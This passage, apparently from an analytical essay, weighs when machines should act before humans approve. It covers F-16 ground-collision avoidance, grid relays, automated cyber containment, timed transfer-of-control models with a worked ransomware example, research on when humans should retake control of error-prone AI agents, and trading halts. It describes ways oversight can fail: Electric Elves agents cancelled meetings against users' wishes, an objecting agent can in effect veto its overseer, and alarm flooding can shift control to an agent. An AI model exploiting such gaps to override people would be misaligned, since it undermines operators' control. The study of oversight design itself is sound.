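The designers ranked the system's principles in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid a collision. The ranking makes sense because pilots can switch the system off, and then it can't protect them. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that the first principle means the maneuver must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft's structure or make the aircraft uncontrollable, and that the pilot must be able to intervene.

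Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots and found that the biggest reason they trusted the system was that it avoided false alarms. Test pilots know such systems unusually well, and several of the researchers worked for organizations that helped develop this one. The researchers warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively, which would cancel out some of the safety it adds.

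The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and states that it can prevent 98 percent of fatal F-16 ground collisions of this kind. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave a newer count of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s when she announced that Israel would install the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The laboratory and Lockheed Martin both helped develop the system, and counting a "save" requires judging what would otherwise have happened. That is easy in some cases. Popular Science describes two pilots who lost consciousness under high acceleration and came around while the aircraft was already pulling up.

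The comparison with warnings is more persuasive than the counts. The FAA VAIL Project reports no fatal F-16 ground collisions since installation, whereas six warning systems had made no difference on the same aircraft type. Training and missions may also have changed, but probably not enough to explain such a drop. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will add the system to two more types of aircraft.

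Two machines that are both allowed to act first can also conflict with each other. A pull-up that avoids the ground could put the aircraft in the path of another one, so the Air Force Research Laboratory began combining ground avoidance with a separate system that avoids midair collisions. A company could face a similar conflict if one agent isolated a server just as another moved essential services onto it.

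### Relays that cut off electricity customers

Power grids let machines act first on a much larger scale. A grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, stays steady only while generation matches demand. When a large power plant fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls, sometimes within seconds. If it falls too far, other generators disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage and can black out the whole grid.

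Under-frequency relays interrupt this process. They measure the frequency at substations and disconnect groups of customers when it drops below a preset threshold. Engineers usually arrange the relays in stages, so that a small group loses power first and others follow only if the frequency keeps falling. A short delay prevents a brief measurement error from setting them off. Human operators normally decide when to reconnect people.

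Unlike the F-16 system, these relays harm some people by design to protect the rest. Planners decide who loses power long before any emergency, and they can exempt lines that supply hospitals. This supports the claim that people can make a hard moral choice in advance and leave only its execution to a machine. Planners probably also choose more fairly than a tired operator would with a few seconds to pick a district.

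But preset limits can become outdated. A neighborhood that used to consume electricity may now export it from rooftop solar panels on a sunny afternoon, and disconnecting that neighborhood would worsen the shortage. The relay will still do so unless its designers accounted for the direction of the power flow. The review that supporters promise therefore has to cover the limits as well as individual interventions.

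### Automatic containment of cyberattacks

Many companies already let security software act first. A program on each computer looks for signs of an attack, such as one process rapidly rewriting thousands of files. When the signs meet a preset condition, the software can stop the process or disconnect the computer from the network. It usually keeps a connection to the security team's console so that analysts can investigate and reconnect the computer. Some products also disable user accounts that an intruder appears to control.

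Customers can usually set the limits. A company might allow automatic isolation of office laptops but require approval for the servers that run its payroll. This limits the disruption when the software isolates a machine by mistake, but the most valuable machines stay connected until a person approves their isolation. Isolation also blocks only network traffic, so ransomware already running on an isolated computer can keep encrypting that computer's files unless the security software stops it too.

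AI agents could go further by investigating an attack and choosing a response to fit it. *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, called such agents rudimentary but expected effective ones to benefit society substantially. Agents have since become much more capable, and the argument for using them has become more urgent. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Curt Aubley (2026) argues that it is time to take AI "off the leash" because it lets defenders detect and repair damage at machine speed. Aubley is chief executive of Sevii, which has a commercial interest in autonomous defense. Ferguson (2026), in *Assume Autonomy*, also expects AI attacks to move faster than human defenses, but urges security leaders to rethink authority, oversight and recovery before their own systems' decisions outpace human control.

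Attack speed is a good reason to let a machine act without waiting for approval, but a weaker reason to give it a wide choice of actions, since cutting one network connection can be just as fast as redesigning the network. The case for letting the machine act first is therefore strongest when its options are limited.

Requiring proof before machines act can let them do more without much added risk. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, has published an article arguing for this approach to software repair. AI systems can now write a small fix for a vulnerable program together with a mathematical proof that it removes the flaw without breaking the system. Under this proposal, a commander could authorize such fixes to go live instantly when a specified threat to a mission arises, instead of waiting for a committee. The proof limits the risk of intervening unnecessarily,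 because a sound fix does little harm even if no attack was coming. But it covers only the properties that somebody wrote down, and there is no comparable proof that a suspicious login belongs to an intruder.

The F-16 system and the relays are fixed-rule automation, so their successes are a poor guide to how an AI agent with broad discretion would perform. Supporters can respond by limiting the agent to the short list of permitted actions from Section 2 and including only actions that engineers have tested. The list limits the damage from each mistake but does not show how often the agent will make one. A company can estimate the rate of false interventions on its own systems by running the agent for several months with its actions switched off and counting how often it would have isolated a healthy server. Real attacks are usually too rare for such a trial to show how many the agent would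 miss.

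## The case for planning transfers as a timed sequence

Supporters of a transfer-of-control strategy would set the order and time limits for handing over a decision in advance, for example by giving the analyst five minutes before the decision passes to the agent. They think a company commits too early if it assigns the decision to one party for the whole incident, whether by requiring the analyst's approval or by letting the agent act first, because nobody knows at the start whether the analyst will answer in one minute or in forty.

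### Office agents that waited forever

The idea of planning transfers as a timed sequence came from work on scheduling meetings. In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California began using Electric Elves, a system that gave each member a software agent called Friday. A Friday could tell colleagues that its user was running late, delay or cancel a meeting, volunteer the user for a presentation and order lunch. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version failed.

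Each Friday learned from its user's past answers which decisions to make itself and which to leave to the user. When it left a decision to a user who didn't reply, it waited indefinitely, while the other attendees sat in the meeting room without any word. The researchers then added a timeout, so that a Friday would decide by itself after five minutes. Performance improved, but some failures were dramatic. One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the timeout forced it to choose. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give.

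Two other failures had different causes. One Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from a few examples. Another delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because its learned rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else.

Scerri and colleagues concluded that an agent should plan a whole sequence of transfers and weigh the burden each step would place on the group. The agents they studied learned some of their rules but chose from a short list of actions, so they were closer to fixed-rule automation than to a modern AI agent.

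### Quality, response time, wait cost and bought time

The model that Scerri and colleagues built has four ingredients:

- EQ is the expected quality of a party's decision. It combines how often that party is right with how much its mistakes cost.
- *P*(*t*) describes how likely the party is to respond at each moment *t*.
- *W*(*t*) is the wait cost that has built up by time *t*. It stops growing at a deadline, when all the harm that delay can do has happened.
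- *D* is an action that buys time at a price, such as moving a meeting back by 15 minutes.

A strategy is a string of letters, where H means the human holds the decision until they make it and A means the agent decides at once. H(5)A gives the human five minutes and then passes the decision to the agent. The two earlier positions, requiring approval and machine-first action, are the one-step strategies H and A in this model.

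The value of a decision is its quality minus the wait cost at the moment someone makes it. Since nobody knows that moment in advance, the model averages over all possible response times. For strategy H, the expected utility is

EU(H) = ∫ *P*(*t*) · [EQ(H) − *W*(*t*)] d*t*, with *t* running from 0 to infinity.

If the agent takes over at time *T*, the integral stops there and a second term covers the cases in which the human has not replied:

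EU(H(*T*)A) = ∫ *P*(*t*) · [EQ(H) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + Pr(no reply by *T*) · [EQ(A) − *W*(*T*)], where *t* runs from 0 to *T*.

The agent should eventually take the decision back if there is some time *t* at which waiting any longer is expected to cost more than the human's better judgment is worth:

(expected wait cost when the human finally replies) − *W*(*t*) > EQ(H) − EQ(A).

Buying time changes the wait cost. Suppose that at time Δ somebody takes an action that sets the clock back by *D*value minutes and costs *D*cost. The printed equations in the paper disagree about the signs, but its explanation in words gives a total cost at a later time *t* of

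*W*(Δ) + *W*(*t* − *D*value) − *W*(Δ − *D*value) + *D*cost.

The first term is the harm before the action. The next two terms together are the harm after it, which grows as if the incident had started *D*value minutes later than it did.

### A ransomware attack minute by minute

Suppose an analyst is on shift but often away from the desk. The numbers in this example are invented. The analyst's decision is worth 100 points and the AI agent's is worth 80, because the analyst more often recognizes a harmless backup job. The analyst takes 10 minutes to reply on average, and response times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of a reply in the next minute is the same however long the wait has been. Waiting *t* minutes loses *W*(*t*) = 0.2*t*² points, which is 5 points after 5 minutes and 20 after 10. The loss stops growing at 80 points after 20 minutes, when the ransomware has encrypted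 everything of value.

If the agent acts at once, there is no wait cost, and strategy A is worth 80.

For the other strategies we need the average wait cost up to a cutoff *T*. With these numbers, the integral comes to

40 × [1 − (1 + *T*/10) · e^(−*T*/10)].

Under strategy H, the cutoff is the 20-minute deadline, so the average loss from waiting is 23.8 and the strategy's value is 100 − 23.8 = 76.2. Waiting for the better decision-maker gives a worse result than letting the agent act.

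Under H(5)A, the analyst has a 39 percent chance of replying within five minutes. The average quality is 0.393 × 100 + 0.607 × 80 = 87.9. Subtracting the average penalty for waiting, 3.6, gives the strategy a value of 84.3, which is higher than that of either one-step plan.

Five minutes is also the best handback time. Waiting one more minute gives roughly a one-in-ten chance of a decision that is 20 points better, which is worth 2 points. It costs *W*′(*T*), the rate at which harm is growing at that moment. The agent should take over when the two are equal:

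*W*′(*T*) = (100 − 80)/10, so 0.4*T* = 2 and *T* = 5.

The condition for taking control back leads to the same conclusion. If the agent kept waiting indefinitely at minute 5, it would add an expected 33 points of harm to gain 20 points of quality.

Now suppose the agent can impose a partial quarantine at the start, which loses 3 points to disrupted work but delays the harm by 10 minutes. With Δ at 0, the formula for total cost becomes *W*(*t* − 10) + 3, where *W* is zero until minute 10. The best handback time therefore moves from minute 5 to minute 15. There is a 78 percent chance that the analyst has replied by then, so the average quality is 0.777 × 100 + 0.223 × 80 = 95.5. Waiting causes harm only in the 37 percent of cases with no reply by minute 10, and this harm averages 1.3 points across all cases. The plan is worth 95.5 − 1.3 − 3 = 91.2.

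The quarantine would still be worthwhile if its drawbacks totaled less than about 10 points. A halt, the subject of the next section, also gains time, but it is a larger step and usually has greater drawbacks.

Scerri and colleagues left out plans that ask several people at once. In this example, calling two equally good analysts at once would halve the average response time if they reply independently. The best handback time would then be minute 10, and the plan would be worth 91.4, slightly more than the quarantine. A company that can reach a second person may therefore not need the disruption of a quarantine.

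### When a sequence beats a single choice

The advantage of H(5)A depends on the input values. The table keeps the same wait cost and changes one other input at a time, without the quarantine.

| Situation | A | H | H(5)A | Best handback time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80 | 76.2 | 84.3 | 5 minutes (84.3) |
| The analyst takes 60 minutes on average | 80 | 35.7 | 76.9 | 50 seconds (80.1) |
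| The agent's decisions are worth only 10 | 10 | 76.2 | 41.8 | never (76.2) |

Using their own estimates, Scerri and colleagues found that a five-minute timeout does well when the user and the agent decide about equally well, but very badly when the user is ten times better. With a poor agent, the timeout loses almost half of what waiting would achieve. This is what went wrong in the office. With a slow analyst, the timeout is worse than letting the agent act immediately, and even the best sequence gains almost nothing.

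They also proved that no strategy is best in every situation. If harm grows at a steady rate and a reply is equally likely at any moment, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting, because it faces the same choice at minute 30 as at minute 0. A timeout makes sense only when something changes, such as the harm accelerating or a reply becoming less likely.

Gaining time is most useful when the person responds neither very quickly nor very slowly. If the analyst in the example replied within one minute on average, the quarantine would lower the value of the best plan from 99.6 to 97.0, because it would give up 3 points for time the analyst doesn't need. If the average were 60 minutes, the quarantine would raise the value only from 80.1 to 80.2.

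To test whether sequences mattered outside the office, Scerri and colleagues simulated random groups of 3 to 25 decision-makers with different speeds and abilities. In 70 percent of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When harm grew very slowly, the best plan was usually to hand the decision to the most capable party and wait. When harm grew fast, it was usually to give that party a brief chance and then take over. Longer sequences were useful mainly when harm grew at a rate between these extremes. The simulation assumed that harm from waiting grew exponentially, so the 70 percent figure is evidence that sequences are often useful within the model, but little evidence of how common such conditions are in real incidents.

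### Seven months of use

The model was implemented as a Markov decision process, a method for planning when the results of actions are uncertain. It lists every state the agent might face and works out the best action for each. A single meeting had 2,800 states, defined by factors such as who held the decision, where the user was and how often the meeting had already moved. The agent looked up its next action in the resulting table. Each further delay carried a larger penalty than the last, and the fourth was effectively forbidden, which ruled out another series of 50 delays.

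Ten people used the new version between June and December 2000, and the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were moved or cancelled, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays without asking. None of the four kinds of failure happened again. The remaining mistakes were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. Some users started arriving early for meetings in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

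Users also wanted to overrule the calculation in particular situations, so the researchers let them forbid or require certain actions. Some banned their agent from moving meetings to lunchtime. One constraint stopped an agent from acting on its own five minutes before a meeting if it had already told colleagues whether its user would attend. A company could similarly forbid its agent from wiping a server at any point in the sequence, however long the analyst takes to respond. People who want to keep decisions with humans might find a timed plan easier to accept if it included such a rule.

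This is decent evidence that planned sequences work better than a fixed timeout for low-stakes decisions, but weaker evidence about emergencies. The users included the people who built the system, nobody compared the two versions side by side, and the worst outcome was a wasted hour.

### Deadlines measured in seconds

In the office model, a human's answer is assumed to be correct and final. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008) dropped that assumption in *RIAACT* after simulations of disaster response in which a human commander directed a team of fire engines. The commander saw the whole city but could not track what each engine faced, and the team sometimes did worse when it followed the commander's advice.

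They therefore added a step between deciding and acting. If the agents expect the human's decision to do substantial damage, they can carry it out anyway or spend time trying to resolve the disagreement. Agents can also transfer the decision to the human, who can transfer it back.

Timing matters more in a fast-moving incident than in an office. If a plan divides time into one-minute steps, it can miss the moment when a transfer is still useful, but very short steps create too many states to compute quickly. Schurr and colleagues treated time as continuous, so their plan could schedule a transfer at any moment. In one test, the plan called for a human who held the decision to try to make it if more than 3.6 seconds remained before the deadline, and otherwise to pass it to the agents, who would decide faster but make worse decisions on average.

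They then simulated a human and six fire engines, with 8.7 seconds before the fires became uncontrollable. The agents disputed the human's decision, and their objection was useful half the time. Following the computed plan saved more buildings than always accepting or always rejecting the human's decision. The advantage shrank as discussions took longer, because fewer of them ended before the deadline.

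*Improving adjustable autonomy strategies for time critical domains* (2009), the fuller version of this work, allows either party's action to be interrupted at any moment. This helps when a discussion that looked worthwhile at the start drags on. Suppose the analyst orders the agent to leave the servers running and the agent objects that files are still changing. The agent can start the discussion and break it off when too little time remains. The plan must then also specify whose decision takes effect, because an agent that can object and then get its way by default can in effect veto the analyst's orders.

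Interest in these methods has revived with AI agents. Mirsky and colleagues suggest using transfer-of-control strategies for these agents, but add that the models would have to account for uncertain tool results, whether an action is reversible, and which permissions the agent holds.

### Errors that predict further errors

In the ransomware example, the AI agent's decisions are worth 80 points throughout the incident. That may be too high for an agent that has just made a mistake, because the wrong conclusion stays in its working notes and the agent may base its next step on it.

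*When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, by Haoze Yan and four colleagues, tests whether recent errors help predict later ones. In one example, a coding agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, even though an earlier search had found the right one. Three minutes later, it reported that the project was missing a login step, although it had already inspected the file containing that step. The researchers call the first an action error and the second a state error, meaning a false belief about the project.

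They describe the rate of errors with a Hawkes process, a model that statisticians also use for events that come in clusters. Each error raises the expected rate of further errors, and the effect fades with time. In its simplest form, the rate at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ φ(*t* − *s*), summed over the times *s* of all past errors.

Here μ is the rate with no recent errors, and φ is the extra risk an error still adds *t* − *s* minutes later. The full model has separate rates for action errors and state errors, and an error of either type can raise the rate of the other.

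Yan and colleagues compared this model with one that ignored past errors but had the same information about the setting. They used two collections of records from AI agents:

- AgentLogs contains the work of coding agents on GitHub. The researchers identified errors in 163 sessions from five software projects and kept 78 sessions, with 52 errors, for testing. Knowing the error history improved the prediction of when errors would happen by 10.0 nats (90 percent interval 3.0 to 17.6), a unit of log likelihood. On average, the model with history gave each recorded error about 1.2 times the likelihood.
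- ODCV-Bench contains 950 runs in which agents worked on tasks with conflicting goals. Among 9,017 decisions, 270 included a failure such as a malformed command. History improved the prediction by 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions (1.9 to 7.0).

The effect is modest and the AgentLogs result is fragile. Only eight of the 78 test sessions had more than one error, and in an earlier test on 26 sessions the gain in timing was small enough to be due to chance. Clusters also do not prove that one error causes the next, because a difficult task can produce several errors independently. Either way, a cluster is a useful warning when deciding whether to take over, but a takeover that only corrects the agent's notes would not help much if the task itself is the problem.

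In a timed plan, such a warning lowers EQ(A). If the agent has just isolated the wrong server and its next decision is worth 50 points instead of 80, the best handback time in the ransomware example moves from 5 minutes to 12.5. The analyst should get more time because the agent's decision is now worth less.

The same paper then examines how control should move back and forth over a longer project. It uses a simulator to train a policy, by trial and error, to choose when to switch between an AI working alone and a human working with AI assistance. In the simulator, human control costs more but allows checking, which is assumed to weaken the link between one error and the next. The scores below combine project quality with the costs of labor, risk and switching. Higher scores are better, and all are negative because costs exceed benefits.

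| Policy | Starting with AI in control | Starting with a human in control |
|---|---|---|
| Learned switching, with error history | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned switching, without the timing of past errors | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| AI always in control | −98.1 | |
| Human always in control | | −96.0 |

The switching policy that used a record of when errors had happened beat both fixed arrangements, and it was the only one to beat permanent human control. A company that switches authority without tracking recent errors could do worse than one that never delegates.

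The share of time the learned policy gave to human control also depended heavily on how strongly errors clustered. When the AI started in control, the human held control for 0.9 percent of the time with the clustering effect at half its normal strength, 46.4 percent at normal strength and 73.6 percent at one and a half times that strength. The fixed cost of human control had a similarly large effect. When it rose from 75 to 125 percent of its normal level, human time fell from 76.0 to 13.7 percent, and the average number of errors rose from 5.1 to 6.2 per run. The policy still met its objective of minimizing total cost. People who think a human should decide for reasons other than cost would have to add those reasons to the score or impose them as constraints.

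These results come from a synthetic environment whose rules the researchers wrote, including the rule that checking works. The environment also reports every error to the policy immediately, whereas a company may discover days later that its agent isolated the wrong machine. Yan and colleagues expect delayed detection to let errors accumulate before anyone takes over, which might make longer periods of human supervision worthwhile.

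The policy also cannot order an immediate takeover. It sets the rate at which control switches, and the switch happens at a random moment. At the highest rate allowed, a switch takes a quarter of a time unit on average in a run that lasts eight. The researchers say critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their model leaves out. The results therefore apply better to supervising an agent through a long investigation than to stopping one that has started deleting backups.

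### Inputs that nobody knows during a crisis

The obvious objection is that during an incident, neither the analyst nor the agent has the numbers the calculation needs. They would have to work out how fast harm is growing and how much better one of them would decide than the other, which would use up the time budget.

Supporters reply that the company can do this work beforehand. It can measure response times in drills, use past outages to estimate the harm from waiting, and reduce the result to a rule such as "call the analyst, quarantine the affected servers, isolate them at minute 15." Scerri and colleagues found that their own software's full decision process was sometimes unnecessary. To decide when to stop collecting volunteers for a presentation, they replaced it with three lines of code that left the choice to the organizer for a while and then gave it to the agent, sooner if more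 people had responded. Collecting volunteers took days, and on records of past decisions, the short version stopped within a few hours of when the full version did.

The rule also doesn't need to be exact. In the ransomware example, any handback time between 3 and 8 minutes is worth at least 83.3 points, compared with 84.3 for the best. If the analyst took 20 minutes to reply on average instead of 10, the five-minute rule would be worth 80.2 points and the best possible rule 81.2. Scerri and colleagues likewise found that small changes to the settings they used barely affected their agents' behavior, although with other settings small changes had large effects. A company should check how its rule behaves when the estimates are wrong, especially the estimate of the agent's quality, since an error there caused the worst result in the earlier table.

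Some errors in the inputs are harder to fix in advance. The rule's clock starts with the alarm, but the harm may have started earlier. If the ransomware has already run for 10 minutes when the agent notices it, harm is growing by 4 points a minute. That is twice the benefit of waiting another minute for the analyst, so the agent should act immediately. A trigger based on the share of files already encrypted would avoid this mistake better than one based on minutes.

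The exponential distribution also poorly describes the response time of someone who has to wake up and log in, because that person almost never answers in the first few minutes, whatever the average response time. If nobody can reply within five minutes, H(5)A only delays the agent by five minutes and is worth 75 points, less than strategy A. The actual distribution of response times matters more than the mean, and a company should measure it before choosing a timeout.

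A fixed timeout can also cut off an analyst who is close to an answer. Suppose the analyst confirms at minute 4 that they are reading the evidence and will decide by minute 8. Waiting from minute 5 to minute 8 adds 7.8 points of harm but gains 20 points of quality, so the agent should wait. The plan therefore needs a way for people to claim the decision before it passes to the agent, with a limit on how long the claim lasts.

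Finally, the model treats each decision in isolation. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that a person handed many decisions is less likely to answer any of them promptly. An intruder can exploit this by setting off 20 false alarms before the real attack. If that raises the analyst's average response time from 10 minutes to 60, the best handback time falls from 5 minutes to 50 seconds, and nearly every decision goes to the agent. A company that plans its sequences one incident at a time could lose human control during a deliberate attack without anyone choosing this. To prevent it, the company could reserve a second analyst for the most damaging decisions or lengthen the quarantine when alarms pile up.

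## The case for halting the process to give people time

In a timed plan, the agent takes over the decision if the analyst doesn't reply in time. People who favor halting the process don't think a slow reply justifies trusting a machine with the whole decision. They would let the agent make one emergency choice, to stop or slow the process, and leave the rest to people. At 3 a.m. the agent would block all changes to the files, which would stop either ransomware or a badly configured backup job, and call the analyst. The analyst would then decide whether to isolate servers, restore files or do nothing, and when to allow changes again.

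Stopping takes less judgment than responding because it requires detecting a problem but not diagnosing it. A mistaken stop also tends to be cheap. Suppose that blocking changes costs the company $100 a minute in delayed work and protects the files just as effectively as isolating the servers. If the analyst needs 23 minutes, a false alarm costs $2,300. By the formula in Section 1, the agent should then halt when an attack is more than about 0.24 percent likely, compared with 5 percent for isolation. If nobody answers until 7 a.m., the same false alarm costs $24,000 and the threshold rises to 2.5 percent. The agent can therefore halt on much weaker evidence than isolation requires, but much of that advantage depends on someone answering the phone.

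### How trading halts work

Much of the evidence on halts comes from financial markets, where automated systems impose them according to fixed rules. US exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 percent in one day. An official inquiry into that crash argued that chaos and system failure will stop markets under enough strain anyway, so it is better to plan the halt in advance.

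| Halt | Trigger | What stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, Levels 1 and 2 | The S&P 500 index falls 7 or 13 percent below its previous close, before 3:25 p.m. | All US stocks and stock options | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, Level 3 | The index falls 20 percent, at any time of the trading day | All US stocks and stock options | The rest of the day |
| Limit up-limit down | A stock's price stays at the edge of its permitted band for 15 seconds | That stock | 5 minutes |
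| Futures pause, as used in 2010 | A cascade of automatic sell orders threatens a sharp drop | That futures contract | 5 seconds |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and large trading firms, describes the procedure for a market-wide trading halt. Each morning a central data processor calculates the three trigger levels. From 9:30 a.m. the processor receives a new index value every second, and it sends out a breach message when the value crosses a level. The exchange that lists each stock then orders a halt in that stock.

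After 15 minutes, the listing exchanges send a message to resume trading and hold an auction in each stock, which gathers buy and sell orders and sets a single reopening price. Other exchanges wait until the listing exchange has reopened. Because a timer ends the halt, nobody has to judge whether the market has calmed down. People use the 15 minutes to decide what to buy or sell.

In March 2020, one step in this process, the halt in futures trading, was still manual. CME Group, which runs the main US futures exchange, did not receive the data feed, so its staff halted trading when they heard about the breach on a conference call. That took about a minute, during which some 4,400 contracts were traded. Since October 2020, stock index futures have reopened five minutes before stocks, to give stock traders a price to go by.

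The limit up-limit down rule slows trading in a stock before stopping it. As the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains in *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, each stock has a band around its average price over the past five minutes, which is 5 percent either way for some stocks and wider for others. Trading can continue only within the band, and it pauses only if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds.

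### Five seconds in May 2010

The best-known pause came during the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, which Section 6 describes. At 2:45:28 p.m., CME's software stopped trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, selling pressure then eased, buyers came back and prices began to recover. CME Group (2010) said the pause ended the fall by letting traders enter, change and cancel orders. The company had an interest in crediting its own software, but the timing of the recovery supports its conclusion.

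Five seconds is too short for a person to work out why a market is falling. The pause probably helped trading software, and people who already knew what they wanted to buy, more than anyone who needed time to decide. It is good evidence for letting a machine halt a process, but weak evidence that people can then take over. The pause also did not switch off the fund manager's program whose sales had added to the fall. That program kept selling until 2:51 p.m., when the market was already rising.

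The recovery was also incomplete. *CFTC and SEC Hold First Meeting*, from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but that far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. The stock market's circuit breakers never triggered, because the Dow fell about 9 percent and the threshold was then 10. Some stocks traded at one cent. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that members of a committee advising the regulators later said the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke.

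CME has since added longer pauses. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-minute stop if S&P 500 futures move more than 3.5 percent within an hour overnight. Real news can trigger such a pause just as an error can. The data vendor Databento documents that stock index futures paused several times on April 9, 2025, after the announcement of a tariff suspension.

### Kill switches at trading firms

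A circuit breaker stops everyone in a market, while a kill switch stops one firm or program. Under EU rules that took effect in 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. Its monitoring must also raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The SEC's 2010 market access rule focuses on prevention by requiring brokers to block orders that exceed preset limits or look like mistakes. Knight Capital's runaway orders in 2012 happened despite that rule (see Section 10).

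A kill switch cancels a firm's remaining orders but does not reverse past trades. If the firm's software has bought $1 billion of shares by mistake, the firm still owns them, and someone has to decide how to sell them.

Regulators wrote these rules before AI agents could plausibly trade on their own. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she warned that agents reacting alike to the same trigger could amplify a crash. She asked whether markets need circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a person being involved in every action an agent takes.

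The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) put autonomous trading agents on the agenda of a public forum on October 28, 2026. EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026) reported that the panel would consider whether and how the agency's existing rules apply when an agent trades on someone's behalf. The agency's chairman promised a "grounded" approach and asked the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*.

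### Why an approaching halt can speed up selling

Investors cannot sell during a trading halt, so anyone who expects one soon has a reason to sell now. If enough people do, the price falls faster toward the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, used a mathematical model to compare the same market with and without a breaker. With a breaker, the price swings more violently as it approaches the threshold, large falls become more likely and trading surges. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, describes how they then checked the model against trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. They found the same pattern, with volatility rising faster and faster as the market neared the closest threshold. These data fit the theory but don't prove that breakers cause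 the volatility, since a market near its threshold has already fallen a long way and would probably be volatile without one.

In Chen and colleagues' model, a circuit breaker can help or harm investors overall, depending on whether people trade mainly to share risk, which a halt prevents, or out of irrational speculation, which a halt can usefully interrupt. *Circuit breakers and market runs*, another theoretical paper, points out that a regulator may be unable to distinguish people who sell because they need cash now from those who sell early because they fear needing it later. Stopping the first group does real harm, so the best breaker is loose when many people are likely to have an urgent need to sell.

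The usual cautionary example is China, where new circuit breakers in January 2016 stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. Falling prices triggered them on January 4 and January 7, two of the year's first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended them. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the breakers failed to stabilize the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information and contributed to volatility. Because the thresholds were only two percentage points apart, anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell before the second.

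The United States had made a similar mistake. On October 27, 1997, the Dow fell 4.5 percent and trading stopped for 30 minutes. When it resumed, the index kept falling and soon reached the second threshold, about 7 percent, which closed the market for the day. According to the MWCB Working Group's history, there was a consensus that both thresholds were too low, and a belief that setting them so close together may have added to the selling. The next year the exchanges replaced them with thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent, which were lowered to today's levels after 2010.

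### Evidence that halts calm markets

The current US thresholds for halting stock trading were first seriously tested in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 triggered four 15-minute halts in ten days. The MWCB Working Group found that volatility fell soon after each reopening and settled at about the level of other turbulent days that spring. Buyers and sellers stayed in the market, and on average the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as much volume as a normal opening in January. Every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

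The group also looked for a magnet effect and found none. The index fell further after all four halts, to between 8 and 12.2 percent below the previous close, but never reached the 13 percent threshold. This is fairly weak evidence about the rush before a halt, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after one second, so traders in stocks had little time to rush.

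The WFE, the exchanges' global trade body, studied the same four halts using detailed records of trades and quotes. Selling pressure eased afterward, on average, and prices reflected information better. Traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. Investment Executive reports that the study also found a drawback, a wider gap between buying and selling prices after the halts.

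Exchanges and trading firms produced both of these studies, and neither had data on what would have happened without a halt. Hui Chen, lead author on the magnet-effect study, saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning in March 2020 and thought it would probably have been fine without the halts. He would rather have regulators look for direct evidence of disorderly trading than rely on price alone.

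Some evidence also supports slowing a market without stopping it. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that trading in individual Chinese stocks calmed as their prices approached the daily limits. These limits cap how far a price can move but let trading continue within the cap, so investors have less reason to fear being unable to trade.

*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulates one way a halt could help. Simulated traders place mistaken orders for a limited period, and falling prices trigger automatic sales for another limited period. Both periods continue to run down during the halt, so fewer of these orders reach the market. But this works only if the error ends by itself. An AI agent with a false belief about the market would resume selling after the halt unless someone had used the time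 to find it and switch it off.

The magnet effect depends on someone anticipating the halt, and in a cyberattack that could be the intruder. If attackers know that the agent will block changes after 200 files are renamed, they can encrypt the 199 most valuable files first. A company can make this harder by keeping the trigger secret and varying it, which a stock exchange cannot easily do because traders need to know the rules.

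A halt also helps little when nobody is there to use it. For example, a 15-minute halt on a Sunday night may mainly benefit trading programs. According to the trading firm Optiver's *5 things you should know about*, the market-wide circuit breakers do not apply outside regular trading hours. The CFTC is now considering derivatives markets that never close, and Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Announces 24/7 Trading Roundtable Participants* (2026) lists staffing among the topics for discussion.

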